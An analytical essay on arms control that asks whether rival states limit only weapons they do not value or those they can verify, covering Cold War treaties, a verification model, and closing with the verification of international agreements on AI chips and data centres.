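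The Seabed Treaty does not affect submarines, as Time magazine pointed out when the superpowers presented their joint draft in October 1969. Both navies already had submarines that carried nuclear missiles and could move and hide, while a silo on the seabed would be fixed and hard to repair. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* describes the ocean floor as an area "hitherto free" of nuclear weapons, so neither side had any to remove. This suggests that seabed missiles would not have been worth buying, but it is less direct evidence than the American reports on orbital bombs, in which officials considered the weapon itself and rejected it.

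In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military uses of the seabed more than twelve miles from shore. The United States refused, partly because its navy relied on listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty covers only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so the listening devices stayed. The broader ban never became a treaty because it would have required the United States to give up something of real military value. Its supporters had to settle for a promise, in Article V, to keep working on further measures.

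### Making it rain on an enemy

The Environmental Modification Convention comes closest to banning something that a superpower had done. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Indochina with chemicals to increase rainfall, hoping to lengthen the wet season and turn the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, into mud. In March 1974 Pentagon officials told a Senate subcommittee about the programme, which had flown 2,602 missions at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. They estimated that rainfall had risen by up to 30 per cent in some places, but admitted that they could not verify the results.

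The programme was tiny by the standards of the war. It ended in July 1972, just after the press exposed it, before the Senate called for a treaty in 1973 and five years before the convention opened for signature. The convention therefore did not force the United States to stop, although the publicity that led to the convention may have. By signing, the United States gave up the freedom to resume the programme.

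How much of that freedom it gave up depends on a threshold. The convention bans the hostile use of techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects as a way of damaging another member state. The negotiators recorded what they meant by each word:

| Term | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | Covers an area of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | Lasts for months, or about a season |
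| Severe | Causes serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

An attack needs to meet only one of these conditions, because they are joined by "or". Clearing fog from an airfield would normally meet none. The cloud seeding is harder to classify. It covered a large area for months at a time, which suggests that a state doing the same today would violate the ban. But the threshold applies to the effects rather than the flights, and the Pentagon could not prove how much extra rain had fallen. A government could also dispute whether a muddy road counts as damage.

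The techniques that people feared most, such as steering hurricanes or setting off earthquakes, are well above the threshold, but nobody knew how to do them. In its planning report on space, the State Department had allowed that weather control might conceivably become an important weapon, but it could not identify any technique that would work. Mexico and some other states complained during the talks that the threshold would implicitly permit smaller attacks, but the superpowers, which had introduced identical drafts in 1975, kept it.

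The convention also leaves research unrestricted and protects peaceful uses, which mattered to the Soviet Union because it ran a large programme to shield crops from hail. Of the two superpowers, only the United States is known to have used the weather as a weapon on this scale, so it may have given up slightly more by accepting the ban.

### Fragments that X-rays miss

The 1980 protocol, a single sentence, prohibits the use of any weapon "the primary effect of which is to injure by fragments" that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. Surgeons use X-rays to find metal splinters and would have much more trouble finding glass or plastic.

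When states adopted the protocol on non-detectable fragments, no army was known to rely on weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Plastic and glass are much lighter than steel, so fragments of the same size lose speed sooner and penetrate less. Their only distinctive advantage would be making wounds harder to treat, which matters little to a commander who needs to stop an attack now. Armies did use plastic in some munitions, including mine casings, because it is cheap and hard to find with a metal detector. The protocol still allows these munitions because it bans only weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with non-detectable fragments, and most of the injury from these munitions comes from the blast.

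The same conference also considered landmines and incendiary weapons, which many armies stocked and expected to use. Its long protocols on these weapons mostly restrict where and how armies may use them. Only the fragments, which nobody wanted, received a short and complete ban. This comparison is unusually helpful to sceptics because the same governments negotiated all three protocols together, so differences in trust or political climate cannot easily explain the result.

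### How the drafting removed the cost

In most of these cases, states were interested in the general subject of the ban but worded it to allow whatever they wanted to keep. Often they prohibited only certain stages of a weapon's life. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, but a state can still design the system, test it without a warhead and keep it ready on the ground. The environmental convention and the fragments protocol ban only use. States can also limit a ban by geography, as the Seabed Treaty does by exempting coastal states within their own twelve-mile zones, or by setting a threshold of size or duration.

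Negotiators can also define a weapon by its purpose. The Seabed Treaty covers a structure only if it was specifically designed for a banned weapon, and the protocol on undetectable fragments does not cover a plastic mine because the mine is not primarily meant to injure people with plastic fragments. If the text still causes problems after signature, governments can agree to interpret it leniently, as Washington did when it decided that a fractional orbit did not count as placing a weapon in orbit.

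These exclusions are direct evidence of what states value, so we don't have to infer it from the fact that they signed. The American exception for listening devices is a clear example. But some exceptions show only that a military service wanted to keep its options open, as Nitze came close to admitting about small nuclear weapons in space.

We cannot judge from a ban's title how much its signatories gave up. The Outer Space Treaty permitted every nuclear weapon that the United States and the Soviet Union had deployed, although "no nuclear weapons in space" sounds like a large concession from two countries that were racing to the Moon.

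On this evidence, the selection claim fits the fragments protocol almost perfectly. It also fits the ban on keeping bombs in orbit, apart from the option the Joint Chiefs wanted to preserve, and probably the Seabed Treaty. It fits the environmental convention less well, because the United States had tried a version of the weapon, although it had already stopped. But these four agreements are well known partly because they appear to have given up little, so they cannot show that rivals sign only agreements like these.

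Jacobson (1984), in *The Crisis in Arms Control*, gives the treaties more credit. He counts the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the deep seabed among the period's real achievements, and argues that without such agreements the superpowers' arsenals could have become even more formidable. But there is little sign in the American record before 1963 that the United States would have put bombs in orbit on its own initiative. Jacobson's argument is stronger if Gilpatric meant what he said about following a Soviet lead, since the ban would then have helped solve a coordination problem.

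## Have rivals limited weapons they valued?

People who reject the sceptics' claim usually point to four treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the ABM Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, the INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) cut long-range nuclear forces. Only the INF Treaty was a complete ban. The others set ceilings, which may require a state to give up a great deal of military strength or none, depending on how large a force it would have had without the treaty.

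### Unfinished battleships

When the naval talks began in 1921, the United States and Japan were in an arms race. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The resulting treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of these capital ships. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

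The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below the size of existing fleets, so most signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to the U.S. Navy's account. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation for naval wargamers, reports that the United States gave up 15 battleships in service and 13 capital ships under construction, and cancelled new naval facilities in Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutian Islands. One of the unfinished ships, the *Washington*, was about three-quarters complete. Japan agreed to scrap ten older ships and suspended work on its new ones.

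The building programmes may exaggerate the sacrifice, because the governments might never have finished them. Their economies were weak after the war, and German submarines had done more damage than battleships had. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that moderates in Japan accepted limits partly because they feared what an arms race would do to the economy. Tight budgets might well have stopped Congress from ordering more ships, but they are a less convincing reason to scrap a ship that was three-quarters built.

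The treaty also has one of the worst records of compliance in arms control. Downs and colleagues list violations by three of the five signatories:

| Ship | Reported violation |
|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, American aircraft carriers | Close to 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000 |
| *Atago*, Japanese cruiser | 20 per cent above its announced size |
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 20 per cent above its announced size |
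| *Yamato*, Japanese battleship | 95 per cent heavier than announced, with 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch |

Two of these entries are weaker evidence of violations than they appear. The American navy justified its carriers' extra weight by citing a clause that allowed up to 3,000 tons of added protection against air and submarine attack, although that clause covered the rebuilding of existing ships. Japan began the *Yamato* in 1937, after the treaty had expired, and did not sign its 1936 successor, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The cruisers are harder to excuse. Japan also broke its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands, though the treaty never defined "fortification". The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations.

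This record is evidence against the strong form of the sceptics' claim, because governments that secretly built larger ships than they had promised evidently wanted them. It also supports the weak form, that states will have more trouble keeping an agreement that makes them give up something of military value. But none of these examples shows a state secretly building extra battleships while the treaty was in force, and the treaty mainly limited battleships.

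### A missile defence that Congress might not have funded

In March 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles at 12 sites across the United States. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts its expected cost at $10.3 billion. Three years later, the ABM Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The US Army stopped work on its second site, in Montana, the month the treaty was signed, according to nuclearabms.info, a website on the history of these systems.

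On paper, the United States gave up ten of its 12 sites and later an eleventh. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows why it gave up less in practice. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for Safeguard's first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed American technology would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. But by that autumn they doubted that Congress would pay for all 12 sites any time soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to about two sites, the number Congress had already authorised.

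This is good evidence for the sceptics, because it shows what officials expected before they signed. If Congress was going to stop at two sites, the United States gave up nothing in the near term by accepting a limit of two.

But those expectations soon changed. In January 1970 President Nixon asked for a third site and preparatory work at five more, and Safeguard's supporters won later votes more easily. Senate debates that summer suggested that Congress might fund a larger system if it protected only missile bases. Laird and Packard then regretted the low limits American negotiators had offered in April. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed placing thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger,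 concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits.

The department would hardly have pressed for four sites if it had been sure Congress would fund only two. By signing the treaty, the United States therefore probably gave up a couple of sites it might have built within a few years and the chance to build a much larger system later. This was a real loss, though far smaller than the original plan suggests.

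The one completed site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and Congress voted to remove its missiles only four months later, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). By then the United States had spent nearly $6 billion on Safeguard. The closure seems to support the sceptics. But Schwartz reports that the House Appropriations Committee expected the site to become almost useless soon, because the Soviet Union had deployed missiles with several warheads each and because a single site could provide only a limited defence. The treaty had created the second problem, so we cannot infer from the closure whether Congress would have abandoned a larger network.

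We know much less about the Soviet side. Soviet negotiators wanted above all to limit the more advanced American technology, which fits the sceptics' complaint that Moscow used the treaty to hold back a rival. The treaty banned testing and deploying new kinds of system but allowed research short of testing, a freedom Laird's department had worked hard to keep. Dodge's claim that it prohibited American research on missile defence therefore goes too far.

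### Ceilings that fitted the plans

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the ABM Treaty, also produced limits on offensive missiles that fit the sceptics' claim much better. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) gives the Soviet limits as 1,618 launchers on land and 740 on submarines. The United States could keep just over 1,050 on land and 656 on submarines. Each side could have more submarine launchers if it dismantled older launchers, up to 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States.

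The United States was building no new land-based launchers when it signed the agreement, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. The agreement limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads each missile carried. Both sides could therefore keep adding MIRVs, warheads that travel on a single missile and strike separate targets. The Nixon administration also went ahead with studies for a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a new bomber.

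SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, was even more permissive in some respects. It required both sides to retire some launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues calculate that it allowed the number of land-based missiles with MIRVs to grow by 40 per cent by 1985. With the cruise missiles allowed on each bomber included, total nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides already planned to build.

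The 1972 freeze may still have required a military sacrifice from the Soviet Union. It had been adding land-based missiles rapidly, and Nixon feared that Congress would not pay for an American response. The freeze stopped Soviet planners if they had meant to continue at that pace, but we cannot tell whether they meant to without their plans.

### Missiles in Europe

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Many were new. The Soviet Union had begun deploying its three-warhead SS-20 only in the late 1970s. The first of a planned 572 American missiles had arrived in Europe in 1983.

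The two sides had different reasons for wanting these missiles. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy its own in response to the SS-20 and offered talks at the same time, so for Washington this looks partly like a coordination problem. But Cameron shows that American missiles in Europe were also meant to reassure allies who doubted that the United States would fight a nuclear war for them. The allies would have had that doubt even without the SS-20, so Washington probably gave up something by removing its missiles.

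The case also shows how military spending can mislead. In *Towards More Competitive Long Term Arms Control* (2020), a set of memos from the Washington research group NPEC, David Cooper of the US Naval War College argues that the United States needs to "arms race towards arms control", much as NATO did before the INF Treaty. A government that follows this advice may pay for a weapon partly as a bargaining chip, even though the budget suggests that planners want to keep it.

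Sceptics can argue that the treaty succeeded because the Soviet Union was already changing. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted far larger cuts than the United States did, and some observers think he was a weak leader who needed a success at home. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman suggests instead that uncertainty in the final months made the treaty more likely. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Gorbachev's advisers had been studying what Reagan's political troubles might mean. Each side had been fairly sure that the other would cheat, and once it was less sure, a closely monitored agreement seemed worth the risk.

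On this account, the thaw had made a deal possible while the missiles still mattered. Even Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a report from the institute that published Dodge's critique, conclude that the treaty was certainly in the American interest when it was signed. They doubt that the ABM Treaty or either SALT agreement brought the United States significant benefits.

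### How large was the START cut?

START I limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its generous counting rules allowed a smaller cut than the 50 percent often described. A bomber built to penetrate enemy airspace counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990), a study of the draft treaty, projected that usable American warheads would fall by only about a quarter, from 11,800 to 8,900. It found that the United States could buy every major new system it planned, including 132 B-2 bombers, and comply by retiring older weapons.

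Reischauer (1991), the office's director, updated these estimates for the Senate two months after the signing. He used a different count and a newer plan:

| American forces | Long-range warheads |
|---|---|
| Deployed in early 1991 | 12,900 |
| Planned without the treaty | 11,500 |
| Planned with the treaty | 10,500 |

The treaty would leave the United States with 2,400 fewer warheads than it had in early 1991. But the United States already planned to retire 1,400 of them, so the treaty required a further cut of only about 1,000, or 9 per cent. The treaty would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year, out of nuclear spending of about $50 billion.

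This calculation assumes that the treaty did not affect the newer plan. In January 1990 the administration still wanted the 132 bombers, but by 1991 it wanted 75. It had also cut its planned submarine fleet and dropped a scheme to put large missiles on trains. Compared with the 1990 plan, complying with START would save nearly $7 billion a year. Reischauer thought that progress in the talks might have made some of these reductions possible, but that budget pressure might also explain them. The treaty's estimated cost to the United States therefore depends heavily on which plan we start from.

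The Soviet Union gave up more. The treaty allowed only 1,540 warheads on "heavy" missiles, about half of what the Soviet Union had, while the United States had no such missiles. American planners particularly feared these missiles because each could carry so many warheads. But the Soviet government signed in July 1991 and collapsed that December, so it is hard to say how many of the missiles it could have afforded to keep.

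### How both sides can expect to gain

Maurer's account of arms control suggests why rivals signed these treaties, even if it meant limiting weapons they valued. Maurer argues that arms control has three purposes, each based on a different view of what causes war. People who blame the arms industry and military culture want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward a surprise attack want stability, so they would limit those weapons and keep others. Those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them. An agreement lasts longer if it satisfies several of these groups at once.

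The ABM Treaty won support by giving different groups what they wanted at different times. The State Department thought missile defences were inherently dangerous and got strict limits immediately. The Defense Department under Melvin Laird saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences while American technology improved. It was among those who insisted on a withdrawal clause, so that the United States could leave once Congress was willing to pay for more defences. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament also came to value the treaty because they thought it would allow deep cuts in offensive missiles.

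The pursuit of advantage is the most surprising part of this account, because two rivals cannot both gain an advantage over each other. Suppose a ban would reduce the military strength of Arden, one of the invented states from earlier sections, by three points and that of its rival Belmar by five. If each state cares only about its strength relative to the other, Belmar should refuse, because it would lose two points relative to Arden. Belmar would sign willingly only if it valued the weapons differently, expected a different future, or gained something else, such as money or a lower risk of war.

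The naval treaty seems to fit the first explanation. The United States kept a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleships, but its promise not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also recognised that the treaty would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. The ABM Treaty fits the second explanation, at least for officials in Washington who expected to win the technological race later.

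Maurer's later book, *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), extends the argument to SALT as a whole. It holds that American leaders used the talks to steer the arms race towards fields where the United States was stronger. But a witness at a U.S. Senate hearing in the early 1970s complained that the United States had naively treated the talks as "a cooperative process". Still, the Defense Department's push for a four-to-one advantage is strong evidence that at least some officials were thinking competitively. Historians have far fewer records from Moscow, so Maurer's account explains American motives better than Soviet ones. The account needs documentary support because, with three purposes to choose from, we could find a motive for almost any treaty.

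In the cases with good evidence, the account explains how a state can give up a weapon it wants and still gain an advantage, because its rival gives up more.

### What is left of the sceptics' claim

Two agreements contradict the strong form of the claim, which says that rivals give up only weapons that neither side wants. In 1922 the United States and Japan agreed to stop building battleships that their legislatures had approved, and in the 1987 INF Treaty the United States and the Soviet Union banned modern missiles that both had deployed. The INF Treaty is the better counterexample to a claim about bans, because it left neither side with any of the prohibited weapons and both destroyed them as agreed, although Russia later broke the treaty. Gorbachev may have wanted his missiles less than earlier Soviet leaders had, but it would be very hard to show that neither side wanted weapons so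 new and expensive.

The evidence supports the weak form of the claim fairly well, that states are more likely to accept and keep a limit the less they give up militarily. Each treaty left its signatories another way to compete. After 1922 navies could still build cruisers, and after 1987 the superpowers could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. SALT is especially useful for comparison because the same two governments were negotiating over several weapons at once. They agreed to limit missile defences, which Congress was reluctant to fund, and launchers, which the United States had stopped adding on land. They left MIRVs almost unrestricted in 1972, when the United States was ahead in the technology and the Soviet Union still hoped to catch up.

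Maurer accepts much of the weak form. In his memo for NPEC, he argues that great powers will not sign an agreement that puts them at an obvious disadvantage, and that large differences between their forces make talks nearly impossible. He suggests that the United States and China might begin with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, since neither country had any and neither seemed to think they would be decisive.

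## Does ease of checking explain which agreements get signed?

The battleships that navies scrapped after 1922 and the launchers that the superpowers froze in 1972 were valuable but also hard to hide. Perhaps rivals limit the weapons they can check, whether or not they want to keep those weapons. Coe and Vaynman have developed this idea furthest, and it is the main alternative to the sceptics' claim that rivals give up only what they do not need.

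Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can usually prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. But inspectors may also see things that would help the rival win a war, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. The CIA described it as early as 1951, warning in a report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

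### A model of checking and cheating

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, which we can again call Arden and Belmar. Arden might acquire a new weapon, and Belmar wants to prevent this because a stronger Arden could demand more in their disputes.

Belmar moves first in each period. It can end the game by taking costly action against Arden, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or it can offer Arden a settlement. Arden decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. Belmar cannot see this decision, but it may get a warning at the start of the next period, and a warning is more likely if Arden is open. Monitoring can miss an attempt to arm but never gives a false alarm. If an attempt succeeds, Belmar finds out at once and has to offer Arden better terms from then on.

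Under an arms control deal, Arden does not arm, and Belmar rewards it with better terms than it would otherwise offer. Belmar withdraws the reward if it catches Arden cheating. If Arden allows no inspections, Belmar has to rely on unilateral monitoring, meaning its own satellites, spies and open sources. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
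| δ | The weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one |
| λ | The chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds |
| τ | The chance that Belmar detects an attempt that has not succeeded |
| S | The surplus, which is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war |
| k | What one attempt costs Arden |
| W | What Arden can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon |
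| V | What Arden can expect if the deal collapses |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat described earlier. The left-hand side is the most Arden can expect to lose by cheating, because Belmar can reward Arden with up to the whole surplus and withdraws the reward if the attempt succeeds or if Belmar detects a failed attempt.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ and k are both 0.1, S is 2, and W − V is 10. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.85. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. If τ, Belmar's chance of detecting an attempt, is 0.2, Arden expects to lose only about 0.53, so it cheats and the deal fails. If τ is 0.6, the expected loss rises to about 1.22 and the deal holds. The deal becomes viable when τ reaches about 0.39.

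If the weapon is less valuable, with W − V at 5 and the other numbers unchanged, a detection chance of about 0.11 is enough. If W − V is 3, the temptation is only 0.185, and the deal holds even if Belmar has no monitoring. These numbers are only illustrative, since some of the quantities depend on each other in the full model. But the inequality already implies the weak form of the sceptics' claim, that a state needs to check less when its rival wants the weapon less.

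If unilateral monitoring is not good enough, Arden can admit inspectors. The agreement then has to meet two requirements. Belmar must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter Arden from it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, inspectors must not learn so much that Belmar would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the deal. If deterring Arden takes more monitoring than Arden can safely allow, the two states cannot agree.

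This trade-off would disappear if inspections revealed only whether Arden was complying. In the model, a deal would then always be possible, however much Arden wanted the weapon. Belmar would learn of any cheating quickly enough to be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of competing. On this view, rivals can ban a weapon they badly want if they can check the ban safely. But the result also assumes that Belmar can compensate Arden for its restraint with concessions elsewhere, which a real government may find very hard to offer an enemy.

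The model does not cover bans on weapons that neither side would build anyway, which sceptics think are the only bans that rivals sign. Coe and Vaynman state in their online appendix that, without a deal, Arden arms only if k is less than δλ multiplied by what the weapon adds to its prospects in a conflict. With the numbers above, the weapon must add more than about 1.05. The model therefore cannot refute the sceptics or explain why states sign bans on weapons that neither side would build.

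### Four historical tests

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily outsiders could check each kind of limit. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and in 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. But aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription let armies expand just as fast.

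Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces, as they had in Germany after the First World War. Even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that this supervision had worked. But Britain refused to accept inspectors on its own territory because some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This is strong evidence for the trade-off because it comes from internal British papers and shows that Britain was hiding a shortage of weapons rather than a wish for more.

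The second comparison is weaker, because a freeze became a much smaller military sacrifice for the Soviet Union over the same years in which it became easier to check. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their missile factories either. By the time of the SALT talks, satellites could count launchers, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two sides limited launchers instead of missiles. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 it had more launchers than the United States.

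The talks on missiles in Europe had a similar problem. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. Moscow refused, and Washington eventually realised that it could not accept its own proposal. Critics nicknamed it "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers found a way to inspect missiles that revealed less. The Soviet Union made its banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the SS-25, which it could keep. The two had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions, so an X-ray sensor at the factory gate could distinguish them by measuring the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspectors would embarrass their generals more than endanger the country.

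Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and changed Soviet policy on both the missiles and inspections, so comparing the rounds does not isolate the effect of checking. The final talks are better evidence. Less than a month before the signing, the two sides had settled which missiles to ban but were still arguing about verification. If the treaty had depended only on their willingness to give up the missiles, the dispute over verification should not have delayed it.

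A state can obstruct inspections even when it has no weapons to hide, as Iraq did. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the weapons without learning how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

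Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq's only reason to resist thorough inspections was the danger they posed to the regime. This probably goes too far, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented that.

Governments can also use verification as an excuse. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and lose the moral high ground. A government that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to blame verification when talks fail, so what officials wrote in private is better evidence than what they announced.

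### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Aircraft were hard to limit between the wars partly because military and civilian ones came from the same factories. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), generalize this into a theory with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is highly integrated, those inspections expose more unrelated secrets.

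Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors at nuclear plants learn little about the rest of a state's armed forces, and many states have therefore accepted intrusive inspections. Warships have many uses but look different from merchant ships, so navies could check limits on them from a distance. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail in what they call the "dead zone", where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Cyber weapons and modern drones are examples.

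During the 1970s, space technology moved into the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections can expose military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose too much about American systems.

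Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. They found strong support for their theory in 23 periods and no contrary case, but the test is easier to pass than this suggests. For technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, they count both the success of nuclear inspections and the failure of the 1964 freeze as support. They also score whether states reached an agreement, but not how much it required them to give up.

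Integration is also hard to separate from military value. Vaynman and Volpe measure integration partly by how many kinds of mission a technology can perform, and planners are usually reluctant to give up something useful for many missions. Sceptics would therefore also expect arms control to fail in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe explain SALT differently from Coe and Vaynman, although Vaynman co-wrote both articles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in silos and launched larger rockets into space from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this made the missiles easier to identify, independently of any improvement in satellites. At least three changes could therefore explain why the freeze failed and SALT succeeded, and all three happened within the same eight years.

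### Cheap or checkable?

To separate the two explanations, we need weapons that states could either check easily or give up with little military loss, but not both.

| | Easy to check from outside | Hard to check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Little military value** | Bombs in orbit: banned in 1967 | Biological weapons, as Washington saw them: banned in 1972 without inspections |
| **High military value** | Battleships: limited in 1922. Submarines: not limited in 1922 | Armies and aircraft between the wars: no limits. Missiles in Europe: banned in 1987 with inspections |

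The ban on bombs in orbit does not show whether states agreed because the ban was easy to check or because they gave up little militarily, since both were true. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American report from 1966, according to which it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program". The failure to limit armies and aircraft does not separate the two explanations either, since governments valued these forces and could not easily check them.

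The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space left out underground tests, which monitoring stations could not always tell from earthquakes. This exception avoided the problem of checking, but it also removed most of the military sacrifice, because both sides could go on developing weapons by testing underground. The ban is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that ease of checking explains which agreements get signed.

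Biological weapons are the clearest sign that states can agree to a ban that is hard to check if it requires little military sacrifice. Research on these weapons is easy to disguise as medicine, and the 1972 convention has no inspections. Larsen reports that the United States could accept this because it had decided it did not need such weapons even if other states kept them. A government that would not build a weapon even if its rival did has less reason to insist on being able to detect cheating. For Moscow, however, complying would have been a real military sacrifice, and it kept an enormous secret programme. In the 1990s Washington still opposed routine inspections, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

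Submarines show that ease of checking is not always enough to produce an agreement. In 1921 the Admiralty expected to hear fairly quickly if another country began building "a battleship or a submarine". The Washington treaty limited battleships a few months later but not submarines, largely because France refused the proposed limits. Coe and Vaynman could reply that their theory compares monitoring with the temptation to cheat, and that France was more tempted by submarines, but that would make military value part of the explanation.

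The battleships and the missiles in Europe best support Coe and Vaynman's argument, because rivals gave up weapons they valued once they had a safe way to check compliance. Checking therefore seems to matter most when a weapon is worth having. This pattern is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish it.

### How easily could rivals check limits on AI?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and states will hesitate to show rivals algorithms used throughout their own armed forces and economies. This prediction goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their data exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons. They suggest that states could regulate observable behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That could be too late if the loss of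 control were severe.

More recent proposals focus on the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, because chips are easier to find than code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into checking the declared uses of large amounts of computing power and making sure there are no undeclared uses, which includes looking for hidden data centres.

How easily states could find a data centre depends on its size. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually recognise its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like what hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study based on public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.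 But if a state hid a centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, others could not be sure of finding it.

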